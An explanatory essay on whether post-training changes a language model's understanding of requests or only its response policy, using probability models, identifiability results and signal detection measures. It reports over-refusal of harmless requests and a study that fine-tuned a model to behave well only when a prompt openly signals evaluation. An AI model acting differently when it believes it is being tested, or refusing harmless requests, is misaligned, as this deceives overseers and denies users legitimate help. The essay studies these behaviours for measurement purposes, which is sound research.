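# Telling a change in instruction understanding apart from a change in response policy in language models

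## What it means for training to change understanding or only response

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text. Developers nearly always train them further before offering them as assistants, which changes how they respond to requests. When a response changes, it is often unclear whether the model now interprets the request differently or interprets it as before but responds in another way.

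A user might paste a paragraph and type "Can you make this shorter?" above it. This is literally a yes-or-no question about what is possible, and "Yes, the middle two sentences add little" is a fair answer, but most people who type it want a shorter paragraph back. If a model often answered the question before some round of training and nearly always rewrites the paragraph afterward, there are three possible explanations, and the user gets the same rewritten paragraph under each. The model may have interpreted the words as a question before and now interpret them as a request for a rewrite. It may have interpreted them as a request all along, but earlier training had never made it act on requests consistently. It may even still interpret them as a question and have picked up a habit of rewriting any text that appears near the word "shorter".

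A model's *reading* of a request is what it takes the request to ask for, including properties such as whether the request is harmful. Its *response policy* is the rule it uses to turn that reading into an output, including how strongly the reading affects the output. Training can change either one, and can easily change both at once.

The difference matters most obviously when a developer is trying to fix a model's behavior. If the model misreads "Can you...?", the developer needs examples that distinguish requests from literal questions, including some where the user wants only an answer. If the model reads the phrase correctly but doesn't act on it, more of these examples won't help much, and the developer should change what the training rewards.

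The two explanations also predict different behaviour on requests that the training never covered. If the model has learned a new reading of "Can you...?", the change should carry over to "Could you translate this?" and show up when someone asks the model what the user wanted. If it has learned a habit of rewriting, there is no particular reason to expect either. Similarly, a model that starts refusing "How do I kill a stuck process?" may take the question to be about violence, in which case replacing "kill" with "stop" should stop the refusals. If the model reads the question correctly but has learned to refuse at the slightest doubt, it should also refuse other borderline requests that contain no violent words. These predictions are rules of thumb, since a policy can generalise widely too.

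An example from philosophy makes the same point. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines navigating Toronto with an accurate map whose compass rose points opposite to the real compass. The traveller reliably gets lost, but it would be odd to conclude that there was no map. Turning the map around corrects every street at once, whereas a wrong map would need its streets redrawn.

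### What each stage of training scores

Training starts with a base model, a term Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) use in *Position* for a model that has gone through pretraining only. Such a model has learned from a very large body of text to assign high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Nothing in this objective concerns requests. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, might respond to "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" by writing similar phrases. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, as saying that predicting the next word is different from doing the task a user wants.

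GPT-3 need not have misread an instruction when it continues with a list of similar prompts, because the instruction could plausibly appear in such a list. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning tests. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a base model that sees "Answer:" may give a wrong option followed by the reason it is wrong, which is a good continuation of the text but fails the test item. They conclude that researchers cannot assume a base model's output is a genuine attempt at the task. For the same reason, researchers should be cautious about treating its output as evidence of how it understood a request.

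Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The objective resembles that of pretraining, with one change that matters here: as Chan and colleagues describe, only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the objective out. With x for the instruction, y for the response and π(y | x) for the probability the model gives that response, SFT minimises the average of

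−log π(y | x).

Preference training comes next in most recipes. Its data consist of an instruction with two responses, one of which a judge preferred. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with a high reward r(x, y), while a penalty keeps it near a reference model π₀, typically the model as it stood before this stage. In the form Bhatia and colleagues give, training minimises

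−E[r(x, y)] + β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x)),

where E is an average over instructions and sampled responses, KL measures how far the two models' distributions over responses have moved apart, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it minimises the average of

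−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on this loss widens the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, relative to the gap under the reference model.

The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one open recipe in which a fixed rule-based checker replaces the reward model. The prompts are mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test. For example, a program can check a length constraint just by counting words.

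Every one of these objectives depends only on the request and the response, not on the model's reading of the request. Two versions of a model that give the same probabilities to the same responses get the same score, even if they differ internally. The KL penalty can't separate them either, because it also compares outputs. Leaving the instruction tokens out of the SFT loss doesn't keep the reading from changing, because the same weights process the instruction and the response, and training adjusts them wherever that makes the target response more likely. So the objectives don't determine whether a given round of training will change the reading, the response policy or both.

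Introductory accounts tend not to separate changes in understanding from changes in response. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes SFT as teaching models to "recognize and respond to instructions". SFT may well do both, but the loss measures only the response, not whether the model recognised the instruction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, warns that flattery and padding can earn a high score from a reward model. When that happens, training can make responses longer and more agreeable without improving the model's grasp of what users asked for.

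Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity. They tracked models' stances on questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", using GPT-4o to classify each response as support, neutral or oppose. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38 in a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters. Most of the shift came within the first tenth of training. In the same base model, SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of support by 0.15.

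Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat has this effect because its responses came from GPT-3.5, which leaned towards neutral, refusal-like answers. If so, the model copied a response policy. But the model may instead have started to interpret such questions as requests for an overview of a debate rather than for an opinion. Their measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it defines a model's values by the stances in its responses, though it does suit their purpose of finding out when expressed values change.

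Comparisons of this kind need a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage, and few developers publish them. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models for which these checkpoints are available: OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B. OLMo 3 7B is especially useful because one of its branches applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT first. Researchers can therefore check whether a change depends on imitating written responses or also appears when the model learns from rewards alone.

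### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem decades before language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would reflect competence directly only in an idealised speaker, free of memory limits and distraction. One of his examples is the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", which nearly everyone stumbles over. On his account, the rules of English assign this phrase an interpretation just as they do for easier phrases, and listeners stumble because their memory is limited.

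Chomsky warned that speakers' reports about their own competence may be wrong, and this warning applies directly to chatbots. A researcher can ask a model how it interpreted a request, but post-training has shaped that answer along with the model's other outputs.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to machines. He argues that people and machines may behave differently because of superficial constraints on showing what a system knows. Two cases from developmental psychology led to opposite conclusions. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that seem to float without support. This suggests that they expected the objects to fall and that poor motor control had hidden the knowledge. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to talk, but their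 vocal tracts could be the reason, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which made the failure look like a real lack of competence.

Nim the chimpanzee matters as much as the babies, because without cases like his, people could explain away any failure by saying "it knows, but it can't show it." That claim is useful only when someone removes the suspected obstacle and the outcome could go either way.

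Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the gap between knowledge and performance with two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The anxious student may be rarer than the example suggests. *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For* analysed data from 309 medical students preparing for a high-stakes exam, using learning platform logs and mock exam results to estimate what each student knew. Anxiety did not predict the exam result beyond that estimate. The study's method is worth copying because claiming that someone knew more than they showed requires a second measure of their knowledge. The claim is only as reliable as that measure, and a mock exam measures knowledge only through another performance.

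Millière and Rathkopf redefine performance and competence to avoid talk of what a model "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily doubting that a success reflects competence but treating a failure as evidence that competence is missing. They call this treatment of failure auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks auxiliary factors that can spoil performance while the competence is intact, such as an awkward test format or too little computation before the answer.

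The factor closest to post-training is what they call mechanistic interference, where one process in a network interrupts another. Their example comes from small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). These networks can develop a general method for the task and still do badly on new sums, because memorised answers interfere with it until further training removes them. A tuned model might likewise still interpret a request as it did before, while a newly trained process overrides that interpretation before it reaches the output. The example shows that this can happen in a network, but not that post-training works this way, and results from small networks trained on sums may not apply to a chatbot.

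In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) suggest that a language model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance in its behaviour when prompted. Their evidence comes from comparing two kinds of test. To find out whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, for example, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or one can ask it which continuation is likelier. The second method requires the model to report on the generalisation as well as have it. Hu and Levy ran both methods on six models, covering word prediction and the plausibility and grammar of sentences. The direct probabilities nearly always gave the better score, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt and the task moved further from plain word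 prediction.

Not everyone accepts that a language model's understanding can be separated from its responses. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy cite, holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. On his view, extra time does nothing for a model, whereas a tired speaker can use it to recover from a slip. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, can correct a model's errors. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, and newer models that reason at length before answering strengthen it.

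In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to base models. A base model may be unable to answer a test in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. This helps with comparisons across training because it provides a way to test a model that does not yet answer questions.

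String probabilities can't settle this question by themselves, though. Hu and Levy measured the same model in two ways, and most of the models they used had already had some instruction training. The question here is about one model before and after such training. Post-training directly changes the quantity they call competence, because SFT raises the probability of chosen strings. If "Sure, here is a shorter version" becomes more likely after "Can you make this shorter?", we still have to determine whether the model's understanding changed or only its response.

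A model's reading of a request can also change without a change in its competence, because competence is a standing ability and a reading is specific to one request on one occasion. For example, a model might be as able to tell questions from requests after training as it was before, but settle on a different reading of an ambiguous message.

### Where a reading could sit in a transformer

If a model's outputs can't show whether training changed its understanding or only its response, we can look inside the model. Nearly all modern language models are transformers, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), and the most common kind learns by predicting the next word. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the running vector at a token's position, called the residual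 stream, and adds to it. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the end of a request can carry information about the whole request. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Tuned models also receive formatting tokens from a chat template, which mark the start of the user's turn and the handover to the assistant. The markers after the request matter most here. At the last of them, the model has processed the whole request but written none of its response, so it is a good place to start looking for the model's reading of the request. Earlier layers may work out this reading and later layers turn it into a response, though the design of a transformer doesn't enforce such a division and some researchers doubt that networks contain one.

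Templates make it hard to compare a tuned model with its base model. Chan and colleagues point out that the template markers are not expected to occur in pretraining text, so a base model has no learned use for them. Researchers often give the base model a different prompt instead. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, added "Response:" after each question for their base models. The two models may then differ in input as well as weights, and either could explain a difference in behaviour. Using identical text for both removes that problem, but it gives at least one of the models a kind of input that its training did not prepare it for.

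## Why outputs alone cannot separate the two: a formal model

Suppose that a request x, including any formatting around it, has several possible readings r, and that a model produces an output y. The probability of that output is then

P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | r, x),

where the sum runs over all the readings. The first factor, P(r | x), is the reading, now written as a weight on each possibility. The second factor, P(y | r, x), is the response policy. Behavioural tests, like the training objectives, involve only the left-hand side.

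The formula follows from the rules of probability for any variable r, so it isn't evidence that a model contains anything worth calling a reading. It is useful because it makes clear what has to stay fixed before a change in one factor can explain a change in behaviour.

### Prompting as inference over latent tasks

The formula has a precedent in research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give GPT-3 the facts that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". The model finds "Polish" the likeliest next word, although nothing in the prompt mentions nationality as a task. Their explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to infer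 the hidden "concept" behind a document, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, because this helps it predict later sentences. Given a prompt, it weights the concepts by how well they fit and averages their predictions:

P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt) d(concept).

This is the same formula with concepts in place of readings. As examples accumulate, the weight concentrates on one concept, provided the examples distinguish it well enough from the others. Xie and colleagues prove this for an artificial setting in which each document comes from one of a family of simple random processes and the model has learned the distribution of documents exactly. Their theory covers pretrained models and prompts made of examples. It applies only by analogy to an instruction such as "Can you make this shorter?" or to a model after post-training.

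*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) uses P(output | concept) for the second factor. This is a much stronger claim because it means the prompt has no further influence once the concept is fixed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's internal states.

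There is also evidence that a model can divide its weight between tasks in a single prediction. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt, such as writing a sum in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. When the prompt ended with "91 + 83 →", Llama 3 70B spread its probability over correct answers in more than one of these forms. A small transformer trained only on prompts with one task each similarly gave roughly equal probability to two tasks when the prompt contained equal numbers of examples of each. Xiong and colleagues write the formula as a sum over tasks and call it an over-simplification. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives the formula some support. It proves that hidden states can carry the weights of memorised tasks in a form that two more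 transformer blocks can turn into the averaged prediction, and it finds that models learn such a solution.

So a probability of 0.6 for one reading could mean that the model uses that reading for 60% of similar requests, or that it gives that reading 60% of the weight on each request. The arithmetic in the next example is the same either way.

### One change in behaviour, two explanations

Take "Can you make this shorter?" again, with just two readings (a request for a rewrite, or a literal question) and two outputs (a rewritten paragraph, or an answer). Let q be the weight on the rewrite reading. Assume that the model always rewrites under that reading, and let s be the probability that it rewrites even under the question reading. It then rewrites at a rate of

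q + (1 − q) · s.

Before training, q is 0.6 and s is 0, so the model rewrites 60% of the time. After training, it rewrites 90% of the time, which has at least two explanations.

| | Weight on rewrite reading (q) | Rewriting under question reading (s) | Overall rewriting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After, if the reading changed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| After, if the policy changed | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 |

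Collecting more replies would only measure the 0.9 more precisely. Intermediate values fit as well, such as q = 0.8 with s = 0.5. If the model need not always rewrite under the rewrite reading, q could even have fallen to 0.1, with the model now rewriting only what it takes to be a question. It would be strange for training to produce this, but the rewriting rate doesn't rule it out.

Even the full text of the replies cannot separate the two without an assumption about the policy, because there is always a policy that ignores the reading altogether and produces exactly the observed texts. For example, a reply that begins "Yes, I can" suggests that the model noticed a question only if we assume that the policy favours such openings under the question reading and not under the rewrite reading.

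### A second use of the same reading

A second response can distinguish the two models if it depends on the same reading and training did not change that dependence. Suppose a researcher shows each model the same message and asks which request the user made, and the model's answer follows its reading. The model whose reading changed will answer "rewrite" 90% of the time, while the model whose policy changed will answer "rewrite" 60% of the time, as it did before training. A direct question is the simplest choice, but experiments have used many other tasks that depend on the reading.

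The second policy doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the researcher knows its reporting rates. If the model reports "rewrite" in 95% of cases where it has the rewrite reading and 10% of cases where it doesn't, the two rates become 86.5% and 61%. Subtracting 10% from each and dividing by 85%, the difference between 95% and 10%, recovers the original 0.9 and 0.6.

Without that knowledge, a second response isn't enough. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) studies models in which several observed responses depend on a hidden class and are otherwise independent. With two classes and two yes-or-no responses, there are five unknowns: the weight of one class, and the probability of "yes" for each response in each class. The joint results give only three independent numbers. With three responses, there are seven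 unknowns and seven numbers, and a theorem of Kruskal's guarantees a unique solution in all but exceptional cases. Models with more readings require more responses, and the paper's bound shows that five yes-or-no responses are enough for four classes.

A researcher could in principle use this result to estimate the reading and all three policies together. This works only if the model keeps the same reading of a request across all three questions and its reading varies between requests. If the model draws a new reading for each question, the joint results add no information beyond the three separate rates. The researcher would also have to label the classes. They might find two classes in a ratio of nine to one, for example, and still have to decide which was the rewrite reading.

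The simpler test, which uses one extra question, assumes that both responses depend on the same reading of the request, that training did not change the second policy, and that the request affects each response only through that reading.

A model might interpret a request one way when acting on it and another way when describing it. Adding the question changes the input, which alone could make the model weigh the possible readings differently. The weight it uses when acting could then have risen to 0.9 while it still answered "rewrite" 60% of the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that only the policy had changed.

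Training may also alter the second policy. A model that has produced thousands of rewrites might answer "rewrite" more often when asked about requests, with no change in how it reads them. If its reading stayed at 0.6 but it now answered "rewrite" in 75% of the remaining cases, it would give that answer 90% of the time, the same rate as a model whose reading had changed.

The extra question may also look like a test, and a model can have a separate policy for tests. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that when a policy can depend on signs of evaluation, finite behavioural tests can only narrow the hypotheses to a class that those tests cannot tell apart. The theorem is about alignment with developers' intentions, but the same logic applies to separating understanding from policy. To show that such policies can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama 3.2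 3B to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary supervised training can produce the pattern, but not that it usually does.

The last assumption, that the request matters only through the reading, is the stricter version of the latent-concept formula. It fails if the model tends to rewrite any text that appears near the word "shorter". It also fails if the model answers "question" just because the message begins with "Can you". Its report then depends on the wording and could stay the same even if the reading changed.

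When this assumption does hold, the researcher can also send a message that is clearly a question, such as "Could this be any shorter? Don't edit it yet." If training did not change how the models read this message, the model whose policy changed should still rewrite the text 75% of the time, and the model whose reading changed should answer the question. But if the new policy applies only to the exact phrase "Can you make this shorter?", the model with the changed policy will also answer the question.

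### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by trying to recover an agent's reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. But people don't reliably maximise any such score, because they forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore model a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, the rule for what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

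Even if an observer knows the policy π completely, every reward function R fits it, because a planner p could ignore R and always output π. For example, someone who eats cake every day may love cake, or may hate it and be extremely bad at avoiding it.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair, and they give three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

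- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the action in π and 0 for any other.

Each of these degenerate pairs is easy to build from π. For any pair that fits, including the simplest one, running the planner on the reward function gives π. Adding a few lines to a program for the simplest pair therefore turns it into a program for a degenerate pair, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum length. How close depends on the programming language, and the argument has to assume a reasonable one.

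If a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs add very little to the length of the description, so simplicity is at best a slight reason to favor a person's actual preferences over their exact opposite.

The other half of the argument is weaker. Simplicity misleads an observer only if the pair that people would consider reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a reasonable pair must specify the exact size of each bias, that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple procedure. One could reply that human behaviour is very complex, so a complex but reasonable pair might be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate pairs would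 then be slightly longer, and a search for the simplest pair might succeed. This reply seems right about the gap in the argument, but it is much less effective against the pair with reversed signs.

For language models, the reading corresponds to the reward function and the response policy to the planner. The degenerate pairs have counterparts too. The policy could ignore the reading, or the "reading" could just be an instruction to produce whatever the model is about to produce. The model could also read every rewrite request as a question and every question as a rewrite request, with a policy that swaps them back. Simplicity doesn't give a reason to prefer one explanation in the worked example either, since each changes one number.

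The parallel also shows that the second-use test gets around the theorem only by assuming something about the second policy. π covers behaviour in every situation, including the answer to "Which request did the user make?", so some planner will fit that answer as well. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that inferring people's preferences requires "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply.

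Such assumptions can greatly narrow the set of possible reward functions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume particular relationships between reward and behaviour, such as optimal choice or choice with a specified kind of noise, and work out exactly which reward functions remain possible under each. They also describe earlier work that narrowed the possibilities further by combining several environments. However, a wrong assumption about the relationship can produce a badly wrong reward function.

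Researchers have more to work with in a language model than in a person. The theorem is about behaviour, but they can examine a network's internal states, alter them, and run the version from before training on the same input. Calling something a bias is also partly a judgment about how people ought to choose, whereas the reading a network computed may be a matter of fact. This may be wrong if, as some philosophers argue, meaning is too holistic to divide in this way. Researchers still need a further assumption to decide which internal state to call the reading.

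### Four possible outcomes of training

Training can change the reading, the response policy, the coupling (how strongly the reading drives the output), or several of these at once. Suppose a model sometimes takes "How do I kill a stuck process?" to be about violence, and it refuses this question 20% of the time before training and 40% after. Any one of these changes, or a combination of them, can produce that rise.

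| | Reads it as harmful | Refuses under harmful reading | Refuses under harmless reading | Refuses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Changed reading | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Changed policy | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Changed coupling | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Mixture | 40% | 70% | 20% | 40% |

The gap between the two middle columns of refusal rates is a simple measure of coupling. It is 50 points before training and stays at 50 when the policy changes, because the refusal rate rises by the same amount under both readings. It drops to zero when the coupling changes, because the model then refuses at the same rate under either reading. By this measure, the changed policy in the rewriting example counts as a change in coupling, because the gap fell from 100 points to 25. A different measure, such as an odds ratio, would separate policy from coupling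 slightly differently.

Counting coupling as part of the response policy is a choice of definition. It fits the formula, since a change in coupling changes the second factor but not P(r | x). However, someone who thinks that understanding a request includes being inclined to act on it could reasonably count coupling as part of understanding.

Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) considers that fine-tuning might slightly transform an unwanted capability (for instance, by negating it), delete it, or strengthen another capability that takes its place. *Rewriting or Reweighting* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from the rate of a behaviour whether post-training removed a mechanism, created one, or changed how the model uses an existing one. The last possibility is the closest to a change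 in coupling.

Mixtures of changes in understanding and policy are probably common, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found one between two tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. In each of five rounds, the models recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. A good recommender could gradually work out how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version was trained on the users' true choices, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal reasoner that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The first agreed with the ideal reasoner 69% of the time, and the second 84%. These rates can't show whether the models had different beliefs about the user or used their beliefs differently, since different beliefs can lead to the same choice.

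Tsvilodub and colleagues then estimated each model's beliefs from its internal states and applied the ideal reasoner's decision rule to them. Agreement rose to 78% for the version trained on true choices and 86% for the other. With the decision rule held fixed, the gap between the models shrank from 15 points to 8. If the estimates captured the beliefs well, about half of the original gap seems to have come from the beliefs and the rest from how the models used them. These beliefs were about a user's tastes, not what a request meant, but the second-use test relies on the same idea of replacing an unknown policy with a known one.

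Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to separate two similar factors using outputs alone, by varying the number of examples in the prompt. Their model gives each task m a prior weight ρ_m, and P_m is the probability that task m assigns to each example. After n examples, the expected probability of the next one is

Σ_m P_m^(n+1) ρ_m / Σ_m P_m^n ρ_m.

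With no examples, this is Σ_m P_m ρ_m, in which a higher prior and better task knowledge can have the same effect. As the number of examples n grows, the best-fitting task dominates the sum, its prior cancels out, and the curve levels off at the largest P_m. The height of the plateau therefore reflects task knowledge, while the shape of the curve before the plateau gives information about the priors.

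They applied the formula to small transformers pretrained on data from five artificial sources. A small amount of SFT on one source mostly shifted the priors. DPO changed more of the task knowledge, and even lowered the probabilities for the source it was supposed to favour. But curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted about as well, so separating priors from task knowledge depends on accepting the formula. Its parameters also don't correspond exactly to instruction understanding and response policy. The same P_m determines both how the model recognises a task from examples and what it predicts next, so a change in task knowledge would alter both.

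## Measuring sensitivity and response bias with signal detection

A single refusal rate can't show why a model refuses more often than it used to. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, compares how often the model refuses harmful requests with how often it refuses harmless ones. With both rates, we can measure how well the model's refusals distinguish the two kinds of request separately from how readily it refuses overall.

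A change in how a language model reads requests can show up in either sensitivity or response bias, and so can a change in its response policy. Sensitivity therefore can't simply be treated as a measure of understanding, or response bias as a measure of policy. Signal detection theory does rule out some explanations of a change in behaviour, and several studies from 2026 apply it to language models.

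### From two rates to two measures

Applied to refusals, signal detection theory assumes that every request gives a model some amount of evidence that the request is harmful. "How do I get into my neighbour's email?" will usually give more than "How do I kill a stuck process?", but the amount varies within each kind of request, so some harmless requests look worse than some harmful ones. The theory represents the evidence from harmful and harmless requests as two overlapping bell curves. The model refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

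Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, and refusing a harmless one counts as a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the sensitivity d' and the criterion c are

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. If d' is zero, the model refuses both kinds of request equally often. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive if the model tends not to refuse and negative if it tends to refuse.

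Suppose a model refuses 69% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones before training, and 84% and 50% afterward. Before training, d' is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 and c is 0. After training, d' is still 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, but c is −0.5.

So the model refuses more, but its refusals separate harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. Someone who tested only harmful requests might think the model had become better at recognising harm, or worse if they tested only harmless ones. Accuracy on an equal mix of the two would fall only from 69% to 67%.

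Comparisons between models also require both measures, because response bias can make the more sensitive model less accurate. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d' than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40), but its predictions were less accurate (80.0% against 88.9%) because it was biased towards predicting refusal (c = −0.86).

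### Training that moves the criterion

The same measures apply whenever a model has to decide whether to do something. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use a tool. On When2Call, an existing benchmark for this decision, the small models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly equal balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls a tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls one in most cases, including many where it shouldn't. The models are about equally good at distinguishing cases that need a tool from cases that don't, but they need opposite corrections because their biases are opposite.

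A criterion from one benchmark is hard to compare with a criterion from another, because it depends on which examples each benchmark happens to include. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test in which a rule computes how strong the case for acting is. Each question describes a situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The situation has a whole-number value v, with the goal at 0, and the tool changes that value by m. The evidence score is how much closer the tool brings the situation to the goal:

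ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

A very dry room has v = −2 and a humidifier has m = +2, so the score is +2 and the right answer is Yes. In a dangerously wet room, where v = +3, the same humidifier scores −2 and the right answer is No. Many of the questions come in sets of four that pair each of two tools with each of two situations.

| | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room | Yes (+2) | No (−3) |
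| Dangerously wet room | No (−2) | Yes (+3) |

All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools, such as what a humidifier is for, but the correct answers also depend on the room. A model that answers Yes to every question gets half of them wrong.

Dong and colleagues gave 1,880 such questions to 44 open models. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to how often it answered Yes at each score:

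P(Yes | ΔU) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ))).

The slope a corresponds to sensitivity. The criterion corresponds to τ, the score at which the curve crosses one half. A positive τ means the model answers Yes less often than the rule warrants.

Within a model family, sensitivity mostly rose with size, as one would expect of an ability. Size alone did not determine the criterion. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well without extended reasoning, 18 were reluctant to answer Yes, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

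The evidence scale is cruder than the formula implies, though. Models responded to whether a tool helped but hardly at all to how much it helped, with a median rate of Yes answers of 0.43 at a score of +1 and 0.46 at +3. τ behaves almost exactly like the criterion divided by the sensitivity, so it also moves towards zero when a model becomes more sensitive but its criterion stays the same. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank of τ.

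A low rate of Yes answers could reflect a reluctance to act or a habit of answering No. To separate these, 16 of the models were also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where No means go ahead. A high threshold for acting lowers the rate of go-ahead answers under both wordings, whereas a habit of answering No lowers it under the original wording and raises it under the reversed one. If τ is t + b under the original wording and t − b under the reversed one, half the sum of the two values gives the threshold t, and half their difference gives the preference for No, b.

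For Qwen3.5-9B, a criterion of +3.37 splits into a threshold for acting of +0.32 and a preference for the word "No" of +3.04, so nearly all of its apparent caution came from the word preference. Three other models showed the same pattern, and the remaining 12 were still reluctant to act with that preference removed. The method removes one part of response policy from the criterion, but the remaining threshold could still reflect how a model interprets the situation. A model that underestimates how much a humidifier helps would look just as reluctant as one that needs a stronger case for using it.

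Dong and colleagues also tried to change the two measures through training. They first shifted a model's answers towards Yes by adding a direction to its internal states, then trained a copy of the model, without the added direction, to match the shifted answers. In a separate experiment, they trained the same models on the correct answers.

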